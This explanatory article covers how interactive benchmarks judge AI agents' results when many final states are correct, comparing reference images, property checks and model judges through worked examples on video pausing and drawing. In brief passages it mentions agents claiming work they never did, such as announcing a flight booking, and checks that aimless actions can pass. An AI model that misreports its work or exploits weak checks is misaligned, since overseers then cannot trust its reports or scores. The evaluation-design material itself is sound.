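# Checking an AI agent's result when many final states are correct: reference images, property tests and goal-based judging

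## How an interactive benchmark decides that a task was done

An interactive benchmark is a collection of tasks that an AI agent, usually a program built around a language model, carries out inside working software such as a phone app, a website or a game. The agent taps, types and drags, and the software responds, until the agent stops. The benchmark then has to decide whether the agent did what the task asked. Its headline number, the success rate, is the share of tasks judged to be done. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these benchmarks from written tests by the fact that what the agent meets next depends partly on what it did before. The paper also finds that most interactive benchmarks still judge by the outcome, however much they record along the way. The decision therefore depends mostly on the final state, meaning the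 condition of the app, the files and the screen when the agent stops.

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, includes two kinds of task whose final state is hard to judge. In one, the agent must pause a video at a described moment, such as when a surfer is standing on the board, and many different frames would be correct. In the other, it must draw a circle in the note-taking app Joplin and then a rectangle inside it, with all four corners on the circle, and infinitely many drawings would be correct.

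### From set-up to verdict

Before the agent starts, a set-up program puts the device in a known state. In *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier phone benchmark, every task runs on an emulated Pixel 6 with fixed app versions, and the clock always starts at 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023. Each task also has its own preparation and clean-up. For a task about sending a text message, the program empties the phone's message database before the run, checks it afterwards for a message with the right number and wording, and then empties it again.

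The agent receives a written goal and a screenshot. It chooses an action, such as tapping at certain coordinates or dragging from one point to another, then receives a new screenshot and chooses again. For the drawing task, this means opening Joplin, finding the drawing tool, tracing a circle and adding four straight lines. The sequence of screenshots and actions is called a run. It ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit, which Rawles and colleagues typically set at twice the number of steps a person needed.

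Some environments instead end the run automatically as soon as the device reaches a correct state. Hartmann and Koller (2024) point out in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* that this makes the task easier, because the agent no longer has to recognise that it is done. The difference would be large for the video task, because an agent that paused repeatedly at random would eventually hit the right moment, and the environment would count that as success.

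The next step is the check, which is any procedure by which a program, model or person accepts or rejects the run. What the agent reports about its work may not match what happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### The goal set and the accepted set

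Hartmann and Koller define success for tasks of this kind through a set of states: the wording of the goal picks out certain states of the world, and the agent succeeds if the state it reaches is one of them. Call this the goal set, G. It contains every final state that satisfies the task as stated. The check has a set of its own, the accepted set A, which contains every final state that it would pass. The two ways of going wrong are the two places where these sets fail to overlap:

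- A false rejection is a final state in G but not in A (written G \ A). The agent did the task and the check counts a failure.
- A false acceptance is a final state in A but not in G (written A \ G). The agent did not do the task and the check counts a success.

Suppose the surfer is standing from second 130 to second 134 of the video, and the check accepts any pause between 132 and 136. The check will reject a correct pause at 131 and accept a wrong one at 135. Widening the accepted range to 128–136 removes the false rejections, but increases the span of wrong pauses it accepts from two seconds to four. Narrowing it to 131–133 removes the false acceptances, but rejects half of the correct pauses. Only the range 130–134 makes no errors, and to set it somebody has to watch the video and decide when "standing" begins.

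Software testers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as sound if everything it accepts is correct (A lies inside G, so there are no false acceptances), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G lies inside A, so there are no false rejections). In general an oracle cannot be both. Barr and colleagues define these properties relative to a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right answer, but they concede that nobody can know its answers except in trivial cases. Benchmark designers are in the same position, and in practice they use the verdicts of careful people in place of G.

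The goal set can also be empty. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a task about the battery percentage in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, where the virtual machine had no battery information to read. No agent could succeed, so the recorded failures showed a problem with the task and didn't measure the agents' ability.

How often a check errs depends on both the size of the mismatch between A and G and where agents actually end up. If every agent pauses close to second 132, the narrow range of 131–133 causes no errors. But the check would wrongly reject a new agent that reacts faster and pauses at 130.5, so a check validated on last year's agents may not be as accurate on this year's.

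### What a check can look at

Every check relies on partial evidence of the final state, so it must give the same verdict to any two states that produce the same evidence. If one of those states is correct and the other is not, the check will be wrong about one of them.

Pixels are the most general evidence, since every app with a screen produces them. A screenshot shows everything that matters about the circle and rectangle. It may not show whether the video is playing, because once the player's controls have faded, a paused frame can look identical to the same frame in a playing video.

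Files and databases are more dependable when the task changes them. Rawles and colleagues rely mainly on these, because an app's stored data changes less than its appearance and many apps store data in the same way. On websites, the equivalent is the server's record. Anthropic notes that WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, checks for some tasks that an order exists in the back end, not just that a confirmation page appeared. But a pause may write nothing to disk, and a file can exist without having the right contents. One AndroidWorld task is to create a drawing and save it under a certain name in a certain folder, and the check tests only whether the file exists. That is reasonable when the task doesn't specify what to draw, but the same check on the circle task would pass a blank page.

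Besides the screen and the disk, a checker can inspect the internal state of the running app, such as the list of buttons and labels on display, the structure of a web page, or the position of a media player. AndroidWorld checks on-screen elements when stored data are impractical to inspect, as in a task that asks for a timer to be set but not started. In the video task, if the player exposed its position and whether it was paused, a checker could determine the position to a fraction of a second, but someone would still have to specify the seconds at which the surfer stands.

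The action log records how the agent reached the final state, including steps that are no longer visible on the final screen. Some benchmarks compare the log with a sequence of actions that a person recorded. Hartmann and Koller call this a conservative measure because it assumes one correct sequence, though most tasks allow several.

The last thing a benchmark can check is the agent's written answer. If the task is a question, the benchmark compares the answer with a stored one. If the task is to change something, the answer is only the agent's claim that it made the change. Some benchmarks use a model judge, a language model (often one that also reads images) that gives the verdict, and designers disagree about whether it should see this claim. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the judge from the web benchmark WebVoyager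 reads screenshots and the final answer but no action log. A later judge, WebJudge, reads screenshots and the action log but not the answer, because an agent may report things it never did.

### One correct state, many correct states, and better or worse

Some tasks, such as "Open the page where I can add an expense", have one correct state for practical purposes. The clock and the battery icon will differ from run to run, but the page is still the same.

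Other tasks have many correct final states that are clearly separated from the incorrect ones. Two examples are pausing during an event and drawing a rectangle inscribed in a circle. The rectangle's diagonals are diameters of the circle, and any two different diameters give such a rectangle. Within the limits of the canvas, the agent can therefore choose five quantities freely: two for the position of the centre, one for the radius, and one for the angle of each diameter.

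The boundary is clear enough that two people who understand the task would agree on nearly every case. Anthropic similarly describes a good task as one where two experts should independently reach the same verdict. However, the boundary is seldom perfectly sharp. The Joplin task asks for corners "exactly" on the circle, and no shape traced with a finger is accurate to the pixel, so any usable check needs a tolerance, a stated distance by which the result may miss and still pass. The boundary can be unclear in everyday errands too. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that books the table the user wanted, but through a different booking site from the one the user named. They assume that most users would be flexible about the site, though a stricter reader of the instruction would define G more narrowly.

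In a third group of tasks, such as making an original drawing, results are better or worse by degree. Hartmann and Koller cite an instruction from MineDojo, a benchmark set in the game Minecraft, to build "an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool". An evaluator can count the floors and the pool, but "epic" has no natural cutoff, so somebody has to pick one. One alternative is to drop the yes-or-no verdict. For MineRL, another Minecraft benchmark, human evaluators compare two runs and choose the better one.

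### How much of the answer the benchmark holds

A benchmark can have more or less ground truth, depending on how much the task's author writes down in advance about the correct result.

The narrowest check uses a single reference image, a stored picture of one correct final state. A task author who knows of several correct results can store an image of each, but the check still rejects correct results that have no image. A range of values covers every result between two limits. For example, a VenusBench-Mobile task accepts any pause in an audio recording from 14 to 16 seconds. A list of properties is more flexible because it can combine different kinds of conditions. AndroidWorld's calendar task requires only an event with a given date, hour, title, description and length. At the other extreme, the author stores only the goal's wording, and the correct result has to be inferred from it.

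An interactive benchmark can check a result in four ways, which differ in how much the task's author specifies beforehand. When the author specifies less, the stored answer is less likely to exclude a correct result, but the verdict depends more on judgment at the time of checking. The first kind of check compares the final screen with a reference image. The second runs a program that tests for the required properties. The third gives a model the final screenshot and the goal, with no reference answer. The fourth gives a model the whole run and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the model scores one by one.

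### Counting the errors

Researchers measure how good a check is by having people judge the same runs and comparing their judgments with the check's results. The figures below are invented and cover 100 runs.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see a success | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| People see a failure | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is the share of successful runs that the check rejects, here 6 of 30, or 20 percent. The false acceptance rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, here 7 of 70, or 10 percent. The agent's measured score is 31 percent, close to the true 30 percent, although 13 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so a plausible score is no evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

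Check and people agree on 87 runs. Raw agreement of this kind flatters a check when most runs fail. If only 5 runs in 100 were successes, a check that rejected everything would agree with people 95 percent of the time and be useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.87, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the check and the people gave their verdicts independently, each saying "success" at their usual rate. Both would say "success" in 0.30 × 0.31 of cases and "failure" in 0.70 × 0.69, for a total of 0.576. Kappa is then 0.294 / 0.424, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; the check that rejects everything gets 0. For comparison, Rosset and colleagues report that the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 85.3 percent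 of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70, the same kappa as the people had with each other.

Kappa does not show whether a check's errors are false rejections or false acceptances. If all 13 errors in the table were false rejections, kappa would be 0.65 and the agent would score 17 percent. If all 13 were false acceptances, kappa would be 0.72 and the agent would score 43 percent. These checks would give very different estimates of the agent's capability, and only the two error rates distinguish them.

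Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that the agent had done the task in 16 of them. That means 10.7 percent of the rejections were wrong, which is different from the false rejection rate, the share of correct results that a check rejects. In the table above, 6 of 69 rejections were wrong, or under 9 percent, while the false rejection rate is 20 percent. Calculating the false rejection rate requires knowing how many successes the check correctly accepted, and a sample of failures does not include them. Such a sample also cannot reveal false acceptances, because the benchmark recorded those runs as successes.

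## The case for comparing with a fixed reference image

The simplest way to judge a screen is to store a picture of a correct one and measure how far the agent's screen differs from it. Subtracting one picture from another takes very little computing, so a benchmark can check every frame of a run and not only the last. The same two pictures always produce the same number. The method doesn't use a language model, which avoids the expense of running one and the risk that it misreads the screen. Anyone who doubts a verdict can compare the two pictures themselves.

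A reference image is also easy to make. QuantEcon, a project that publishes open-source tools for economics, uses images to test the design of its websites. Its *Visual regression testing (Playwright)* points out that a person can review the difference between two images, while other tests need someone to write down in advance what should be true. For a benchmark, the task's author can do the task once and save a screenshot.

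A reference image shows only one correct final state, so comparing against it works only if correct results look much the same every time or if the comparison can ignore whatever varies.

### Matching part of the screen

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, test agents on 500 short tasks in ten games for the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console from 1989. The tasks include reading a sign, buying an item and winning a fight. The games run in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. A checker could in principle read the game's memory, but many of these games, especially fan-made ones, have no public documentation of what they store where. Ashok and colleagues therefore look for success on the screen, and they build each check by hand:

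1. One of the authors plays to the point where the task should begin and saves the complete contents of the console's memory.
2. The author does the task and, at the moment of success, saves the pixels of one rectangle of the screen, such as the dialogue box that announces a new item.
3. The author reloads the starting point and replays the task, to confirm that the check responds at the moment of success and not before.

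During a run, a program cuts the same rectangle out of every frame and computes the mean absolute pixel difference:

d = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − rᵢ|

Here N is the number of pixels in the rectangle, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the agent's frame, and rᵢ is its brightness in the reference. The program counts a match if d is at most 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, at most 20 pixels in a rectangle of 2,000 can flip completely. Across the whole screen of 160 by 144 pixels, the same limit would let 230 pixels flip, enough to change several letters of a message. Cropping makes the check stricter about the part that matters and excludes irrelevant differences elsewhere, such as where the character is standing.

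The threshold can be this tight because the rendering is deterministic. The same button presses from the same saved state always produce the same frames. Agents press different buttons, so their screens will differ along the way, but the console has only a few shades to draw with and draws a given dialogue box identically each time. Ashok and colleagues also use the same text speed and box style in every saved state, since a player could otherwise change them. The same event then produces the same pixels, and accidental matches are rare.

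Checking every frame can also catch a message that disappears before the agent's next observation, since each button press takes up 19 frames and the agent sees only the last. Building the check from a real playthrough guarantees that every task is possible, which rules out cases like the OSWorld battery task that no agent could complete.

The method does limit which tasks the benchmark can include. A task qualifies only if success always produces a distinct screen. Ashok and colleagues leave out tasks whose result the game never displays, or displays only if the player later opens a certain menu. This selection is part of why the check is reliable, but they acknowledge that it also biases the benchmark towards events with immediate visual feedback.

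The author must also choose a screen that no failed attempt would produce. One of the Pokémon tasks is to defeat a creature called Golbat with a "super effective" attack, but a reference image of the message that Golbat had fainted would match after a win by any attack. The run also ends in success at the first matching frame, so an agent told to move the cursor onto the command LOOK could pass by moving the cursor around the menu aimlessly.

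### Comparing fingerprints of whole frames

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) has agents play entire commercial games from the 1990s and measures how far they get. Its reference images are frames from YouTube walkthroughs, in which a person plays a game from start to finish. Each frame shows a milestone and is stored with the time at which it appears in the video. An agent's score is the time of the furthest milestone it reached, as a percentage of the walkthrough's length. In the platform game *Kirby's Dream Land*, reaching the first milestone gives a score of 4.81 percent.

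Some moments in these games look the same whichever of the many possible routes a player takes. When a player of *Pokémon Red* defeats a gym leader, one of the game's main opponents, the game always shows the same background and text, with the player facing the leader.

A frame from an online video will still differ slightly from the emulator's own frame, because of compression or a different picture format. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare perceptual hashes, short strings of bits that summarise what a picture looks like, so that similar pictures get similar strings. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey cells and computes their average brightness. It then writes a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest, which gives 64 bits. Shrinking the picture removes fine detail, so small flaws in the video change few of the bits.

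The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. By default, Zhang and colleagues count two frames as a match if the distance is below 12. With 64-bit hashes, that would allow up to 11 bits to differ, or about a sixth. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about half their bits, but frames from the same game often share scenery and a status display, so their hashes can be closer. For *Kirby's Dream Land*, Zhang and colleagues lower the threshold to between 6 and 8.

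Their results allow a small test of the method, because they also estimated by hand how far each agent had got in the seven public games, and in three of those games again with the clock stopped while the agent was thinking, for a total of 70 runs. By the hand estimates, six runs passed the first milestone, and the same six passed it according to the published scores. This is good evidence against false acceptances near the start of a game, but weak evidence about false rejections, because there were only six successes to miss. The later milestones remain untested, and an error there could be large. The program compares every frame with every milestone and counts the furthest match, so a single false match with the start of the fifth stage of *Kirby's Dream Land* would raise an agent's score to 66.58 percent.

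Zhang and colleagues describe a limit of their own method. In the puzzle game *The Incredible Machine*, a tiny picture of a textbook shows that a level is complete. Something so small barely changes a hash of the whole screen, so a screen without the textbook may still match the reference image. They plan to fix this by comparing a cropped rectangle, as Ashok and colleagues do.

The other limit is that irrelevant differences can make a correct result fail the check. *Kirby's Dream Land* displays a health bar, and the agent may reach a milestone with less health than the player in the video. Flaws in the video and differences in picture format have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues propose tuning the threshold by hand, for each milestone if necessary. But if both problems occur on the same screen, a threshold loose enough to tolerate the health bar would also overlook the textbook. A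 crop that includes the textbook and excludes the health bar would solve both. Hand-tuning also makes the check a little less objective, because somebody picks the threshold after looking at a few examples, and it may not suit later runs.

### Letting a model compare two pages

Phone screens vary in more ways than Game Boy screens, and a designer can't always crop out the varying parts beforehand. Gong and colleagues use a reference image for tasks in which the agent must find a particular page and leave it open, such as the page for adding an expense in the app Pro Expense. In this check, which they label Judge 4, they give a vision-language model the task's goal, a reference screenshot of the correct page and the agent's last screenshot, and ask it whether the two screenshots show the same interface. They instruct the model to ignore minor differences, such as the time, the battery level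 and temporary pop-ups, and to focus on the layout and the visible controls. In their example, a screenshot of the right page passes despite showing a different time, and a screenshot of another page in the same app fails.

This gives up part of the case for reference images, since the verdict again depends on a model and might vary, but no one has to specify a threshold or list every region that may change. A program could easily mask the clock, which stays in one place, but not a pop-up that might appear anywhere. The model's task is also fairly narrow, because it only has to decide whether two pictures show the same page, without working out from the goal what the right page looks like. For video and drawing tasks, where many different screens would be correct, Gong and colleagues use no reference image at all.

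A model that compares pictures can judge wrongly if its reference is faulty. *RefGlitch-Bench* (2026) describes a method for finding visual glitches in game recordings, in which a model judges each frame with the help of an earlier frame from the same video. The earlier frame may itself contain a glitch and mislead the model, so the prompt includes a warning whenever the model has already classified that frame as faulty. A benchmark with stored references has a simpler safeguard, since a person can check each reference once before anyone uses it.

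### What software testers learned from snapshots

Software developers used reference images before benchmark designers did, in a practice called snapshot testing. A test program opens a web page and takes a screenshot, which a person approves. After each change to the code, the program repeats the same steps and compares the new screenshot with the approved one. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the program flags the page for a person to review. *SnapshotAssertions*, part of the documentation for the browser-testing tool Playwright, describes two tolerance settings. One limits how many pixels may differ, and the other adjusts how strictly the program matches them.

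Even the same page doesn't always produce the same pixels. *Visual Regression Testing*, the guide for another testing tool, Vitest, attributes this mainly to fonts, which Windows, macOS and Linux draw differently, and also to graphics drivers and browser versions. Vitest therefore includes the browser and operating system in the name of each reference file. The best protection, according to the guide, is to run every test in one tightly controlled environment. AndroidWorld's fixed set-up serves the same purpose. Developers who control the environment this way can set very strict limits. A test configuration in the code repositories of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, allows only one differing pixel, and none when developers renew the reference images, so that an image that barely passes on one machine doesn't later fail on another.

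A controlled environment is not enough when the software behaves randomly. For *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games* (2022), Macklon, Antoszko and colleagues built a small browser game in which a Viking catches logs thrown at random. They introduced 24 visual bugs, such as a missing ship or a beard of the wrong colour, and tested for each bug ten times. To set the tolerance, they ran the game ten times without bugs and chose the strictest value that would have raised no false alarm.

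With that tolerance, snapshot testing caught the bug in 107 of 240 attempts, or 44.6 percent. For a check on an agent's work, that would be a false acceptance rate of about 55 percent. It detected a missing ship all ten times, but a missing Viking, the player's own character, only once. The randomly placed logs changed more pixels than many of the bugs did, so a tolerance wide enough to allow for the logs also let those bugs pass.

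Macklon and colleagues instead propose a method that uses a reference image for each object. The game keeps an internal list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and rotations. The program uses this list to cut each object out of the screenshot, adjusts the original artwork to the same position and rotation, and compares the two. With three of the four similarity measures they tried, this caught the bug in all 240 attempts. The fourth, which counts the pixels that match exactly, caught 75 percent. The comparison took about three seconds longer per screenshot, and it requires access to the game's list of objects. The researchers tested only one game, which they wrote themselves, and they expect other games to need different thresholds. Still, both methods relied on stored pictures and were tested on the same 24 bugs, so the contrast shows that the failure came from comparing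 the whole scene.

Snapshot testing is also easier than checking an agent's result in a benchmark, because the developer scripts the same clicks every time and wants to know whether anything has changed. An agent chooses its own clicks, so two successful runs may leave different text in a search box or a list scrolled to different places, even on identical devices.

### When a fixed reference is the right choice

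A fixed reference image suits a task if some part of the screen looks the same after every success and different after every failure. The designer must also be able to isolate that part by cropping, controlling the device, or telling a model what to ignore. Confirmation messages, menus and settings pages often qualify. A page of live search results may not, although its heading might.

A designer can test this before publishing a task. Several people complete the task by different routes, and several others stop just short or make a plausible mistake. The designer measures the Hamming distance between each result and the reference. Suppose the successes lie at distances of 0 to 5 and the failures at 14 or more. Any threshold between 5 and 14 classifies the whole sample correctly, and the gap leaves some room for runs that nobody anticipated. If the successes reach 15 and the failures begin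 at 9, no threshold separates them, and the designer needs a better crop or a different kind of check.

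## Why one reference image fails for video seeking and open-ended drawing

A reference image needs a gap between the correct results and the wrong ones. Write d(s, r) for the distance between a final state s and the reference r, by whatever measure the check uses. A tolerance τ makes no errors if

- d(s, r) ≤ τ for every correct state s, and
- d(s, r) > τ for every wrong state s that an agent might leave.

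Video and drawing tasks often have no such τ, because two correct states can look very different, and a wrong state can look almost exactly like the reference.

Choosing a better reference image helps only up to a point. Pixel difference and Hamming distance both obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If two correct states are a distance D apart, any reference is therefore at least D/2 from one of them, and the tolerance must be at least D/2 to accept both.

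### Pausing a video

At 30 frames a second, an event that lasts two seconds has about 60 correct frames, and the task's author stores one of them as the reference. If the camera holds still and little moves, the other 59 may be close to it. But if the video cuts from a beach view of the surfer to a drone view halfway through the event, half of the correct frames show a different scene from the reference. A tolerance wide enough to accept them would also accept much of the rest of the video.

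A wrong frame can also match the reference image exactly. If the task is to pause when the surfer first stands up, and the video later replays the same footage, an agent could pause during the replay and still pass the strictest tolerance. A better similarity measure wouldn't help, because the two images are identical.

A static shot can cause problems for a reference image even without repetition. For example, a fixed camera might film a pedestrian crossing, and the task might be to pause the video while the signal is green. Each passing car changes far more pixels than the signal does, as the randomly thrown logs do in the Viking game, so two correct frames can differ more from each other than from a frame with a red signal. Cropping the image to the signal would solve this case, but not if the camera moved.

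### Drawing a circle and a rectangle

In a worked example of the drawing task, the canvas is a white square of 400 by 400 pixels (160,000 in total), and the lines are black and 5 pixels wide. The reference image shows a circle of radius 100 pixels centered on the canvas, with a 160 by 120 pixel rectangle inside it. The rectangle's diagonal is √(160² + 120²) = 200 pixels, the same as the circle's diameter, so all four corners lie on the circle.

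The circle covers about 2π × 100 × 5 = 3,142 pixels and the rectangle 2 × (160 + 120) × 5 = 2,800. They overlap by about 146 pixels at the corners, which leaves 5,796 black pixels. A blank canvas therefore differs from the reference in 5,796 of 160,000 pixels, or 3.6 percent.

The same drawing moved 50 pixels to the right is still correct, since the task doesn't specify a position. The moved drawing and the reference have about 1,270 black pixels in common, mostly along the top and bottom of the rectangle. The remaining 4,526 black pixels of each drawing fall on white in the other, so the two pictures differ in 9,052 pixels, or 5.7 percent. The blank canvas differs from the reference in fewer pixels, so this measure scores it above the correct drawing.

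Two more cases keep the circle exactly where it is in the reference:

| Final canvas | Correct? | Pixels that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Circle without a rectangle | No | 1.7% |
| Same circle, rectangle turned on its side | Yes | 3.2% |
| Blank | No | 3.6% |
| Whole drawing moved 50 pixels to the right | Yes | 5.7% |

The tolerance would have to be at least 5.7 percent to accept both correct drawings, but below 1.7 percent to reject both wrong ones. Applying the 1 percent limit from the Game Boy tasks would avoid false acceptances here, but would also reject nearly every correct drawing.

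The moved drawing does so badly because each misplaced line counts as two errors, one where the reference has a line and the drawing doesn't, and another where the drawing has a line and the reference doesn't. A missing line counts as only one error. Weather forecasters call this double counting the "double penalty". *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that a forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized both for missing the actual storm and for predicting one where none occurred.

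The penalty is greatest for fine detail. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), also about weather, treats a feature as a wave of amplitude A that repeats ℓ times around the globe. If the forecast displaces the wave by an angle Δ, the mean squared error is A²(1 − cos ℓΔ). Omitting the wave gives an error of A²/2, so displacing it by more than a sixth of a wavelength is worse than leaving it out. Thin lines are similarly sensitive to displacement. In the drawing example, a sideways shift of 10 pixels, twice the width of a line, is enough for the blank canvas to score better.

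A more typical drawing would not make a better reference either. Two correct drawings of this size can fit in opposite corners of the canvas without touching, in which case they differ in 7.2 percent of pixels. By the D/2 rule, any reference needs a tolerance of at least 3.6 percent to accept both. The blank canvas probably has the smallest average difference from all the correct drawings, because any given pixel is white in most of them.

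A program could shift the agent's picture to the position that best fits the reference before comparing the two. It would then accept the moved drawing but not the one with the turned rectangle. If the program could also rotate the picture, it would accept that one too, but it would still reject a circle with a square in it, which also satisfies the task. Each added adjustment covers one more way correct drawings can vary, and a designer who lists all those ways has in effect described the required properties.

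### More sophisticated measures of similarity

A common, less crude alternative to counting pixels is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows and averages the results. A score of 1 means the pictures are identical. On a mostly empty picture, however, most windows contain only background and match regardless of what was drawn.

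*Back2Struct* (2026) reports that, in research on turning images back into editable code, evaluators often substitute a plain white image when the generated code fails to run. In one comparison, this white image scored better than a successful rendering on both SSIM and LPIPS, a measure based on a trained neural network. In another, it had an SSIM of 0.9088. Substituting a black image instead sharply lowered the scores for failures. A benchmark can't make that substitution when an agent leaves a drawing canvas blank, because the blank canvas is the agent's actual result.

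Another remedy is to ignore the background. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026), which compares pictures of reconstructed 3D models with the originals, gives background pixels zero weight for this reason. Limiting the area compared can change the score considerably. In *SketchAssist* (2025), a study of sketch editing, one model's SSIM is 0.853 over the whole picture but 0.601 within the edit region.

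For the circle and rectangle, this remedy fixes the problem of the background but not that of misalignment. If the check looks only at the pixels that are black in the reference, the blank canvas matches none of them and the moved drawing matches 22 percent. But the circle without a rectangle matches 54 percent, almost as much as the correct drawing with the turned rectangle, which matches 56 percent, and an entirely black canvas matches perfectly. *SketchAssist* likewise attributes the weakness of pixel measures on sketches to both misalignment and the background.

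In *sketch2code*, Robinson (2018) built two programs that turn a hand-drawn page layout into a website and computed SSIM and squared pixel error on 250 sketches. Robinson published the results so that others could compare their work, but declined to interpret them, because small layout differences that a person would consider harmless can distort the scores.

### EASEL: when the task is to copy the reference

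The blank-canvas problem also arises in a benchmark where the goal is to reproduce the reference. *Paint What You See* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EASEL, in which an agent must copy a given picture onto a blank canvas, one brush stroke at a time. The agent specifies each stroke with 13 numbers for the path, thickness, opacity and colour, and then sees the updated canvas. There are 110 pictures, from simple shapes to natural scenes, and the agent has between 32 and 128 strokes. A copy in the wrong place is a bad copy here, so comparing the canvas with the reference is appropriate in principle.

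The similarity score combines three measures:

S = 0.5 × SSIM + 0.3 × (1 − colour difference) + 0.2 × edge overlap

The colour difference is the average difference in red, green and blue, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Edge overlap, or edge IoU, is the number of edge pixels that the two pictures share, divided by the number that appear in either. Liu and colleagues tested 25 models and also scored some canvases that required no skill:

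| Canvas | Similarity | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Blank white | 0.446 | 0 |
| Filled with the reference's mean colour | 0.534 | 0 |
| Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.535 | 0.053 |
| Painting program, similar number of strokes | 0.665 | 0.281 |
| Painting program, 250 steps | 0.715 | 0.563 |

The best model barely beat a canvas of one flat colour, and 21 of the 25 models scored below the blank canvas. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.499 at the best point of each attempt but 0.426 at the end, so its later strokes lowered its score.

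Liu and colleagues reply that edge overlap distinguishes Gemini's pictures, which contain some of the right outlines, from flat fills, which all have an edge overlap of zero. They add that the painting program, which other researchers trained specifically to reproduce pictures with strokes, scores far above both, so the task is possible and higher scores are achievable.

This is a good defence of the benchmark's ability to recognise a skilled copy, but a less convincing one of the combined score at the lower end, where nearly all the models are. Edge overlap adds only 0.2 × 0.053, or about 0.01, to Gemini's score. On the other two measures together, Gemini gets 0.524 and the flat fill gets 0.534. From the combined score alone, a reader can't tell an agent that attempted the picture from one that filled the canvas with a single colour.

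Edge overlap wouldn't work for the Joplin task either. On the black pixels of the earlier example, the same formula correctly scores the moved drawing (0.12) above the blank canvas (0). But it scores the correct drawing with the turned rectangle (0.39) below the circle with no rectangle (0.54). The score is higher when lines are in the same place as the reference's, but the task doesn't specify where to draw them.

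Liu and colleagues don't use the similarity score for tasks described in words. When the instruction is to write "hello" on a blank canvas, for example, a model reads the letters, and the score depends on how many it recognises in the right positions.

### How a video-search competition separates the two kinds of task

The organisers of the Video Browser Showdown, an annual competition in searching large video collections, have dealt for years with tasks that have many correct answers. The largest collection in 2025 contained 28,450 videos totalling 3,800 hours (Rossetto, Schoeffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the 2025 Video Browser Showdown*). The competition includes two kinds of task that need different checks, and its *call for papers* for 2027 still lists both.

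In a known-item task, competitors see one particular scene or read a description of it, and must find it. The organisers know where the scene is, so a server can check each answer automatically without comparing pictures. *Interactive Video Retrieval in the Age of Effective Joint Embedding Deep Models* (Lokoč, Andreadis and colleagues, 2023) states that any frame from the target segment counts as correct, so a cut within the segment does no harm. The remaining risk is a second copy of the scene. *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval* (Sauter, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) notes that the assumption of a single correct answer holds only if the collection contains no duplicates.

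In an ad-hoc task, competitors must find as many clips as they can that fit a short description, such as a teddy bear outdoors or someone riding a horse. Rossetto and colleagues explain that the collection is too large for anyone to mark all the correct clips in advance, so people judge the answers as they arrive. Eight researchers served as judges in 2025.

Live judging takes a lot of work. Teams submitted 18,124 answers across all kinds of task in 2022, and Lokoč and colleagues acknowledge that ad-hoc tasks often overloaded the judges with thousands of answers. The organisers then decided to ask for only one correct shot from each video, and Sauter and colleagues report that the total fell to 4,452 in 2023. The judges' verdicts can also be disputed. In a 2022 task about people balancing on a bar, railing or rope, eleven teams submitted the same shot and the judge rejected it.

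Pausing a video at an event is closer to a known-item task, because there is only one video and a person can watch all of it beforehand. Drawing is closer to an ad-hoc task, because nobody can list all the correct drawings.

### Storing several references

If one reference image rejects too many correct results, a checker can store several and accept any result that is close enough to one of them. This works well when the correct results fall into a few groups, such as a settings page in light and dark colour schemes, with one reference for each.

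The Video Browser Showdown, a video competition, also keeps a stored set of correct clips. According to its *Video Dataset* page, judges rule only on ad-hoc answers that aren't already in the set. This saves work, but the organisers don't treat the set as complete.

Building such a set takes a lot of work. At TRECVID, a series of video-search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessors watch the clips that participating systems rank highest. *TRECVID 2019* (2020) reports that they judged 141,599 shots and found 6,592 relevant ones, or 4.7 percent. Even then, the assessors never saw correct clips that no system had ranked highly enough.

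In *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?*, Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 81 tasks from the competition's 2024 to 2026 editions, 13 of them ad-hoc. Without live judges, they reused a verdict from the original competitions only when the agent's answer came from the same video as an already judged answer and lay within one second of it. They left all other answers unjudged and note that some may be correct.

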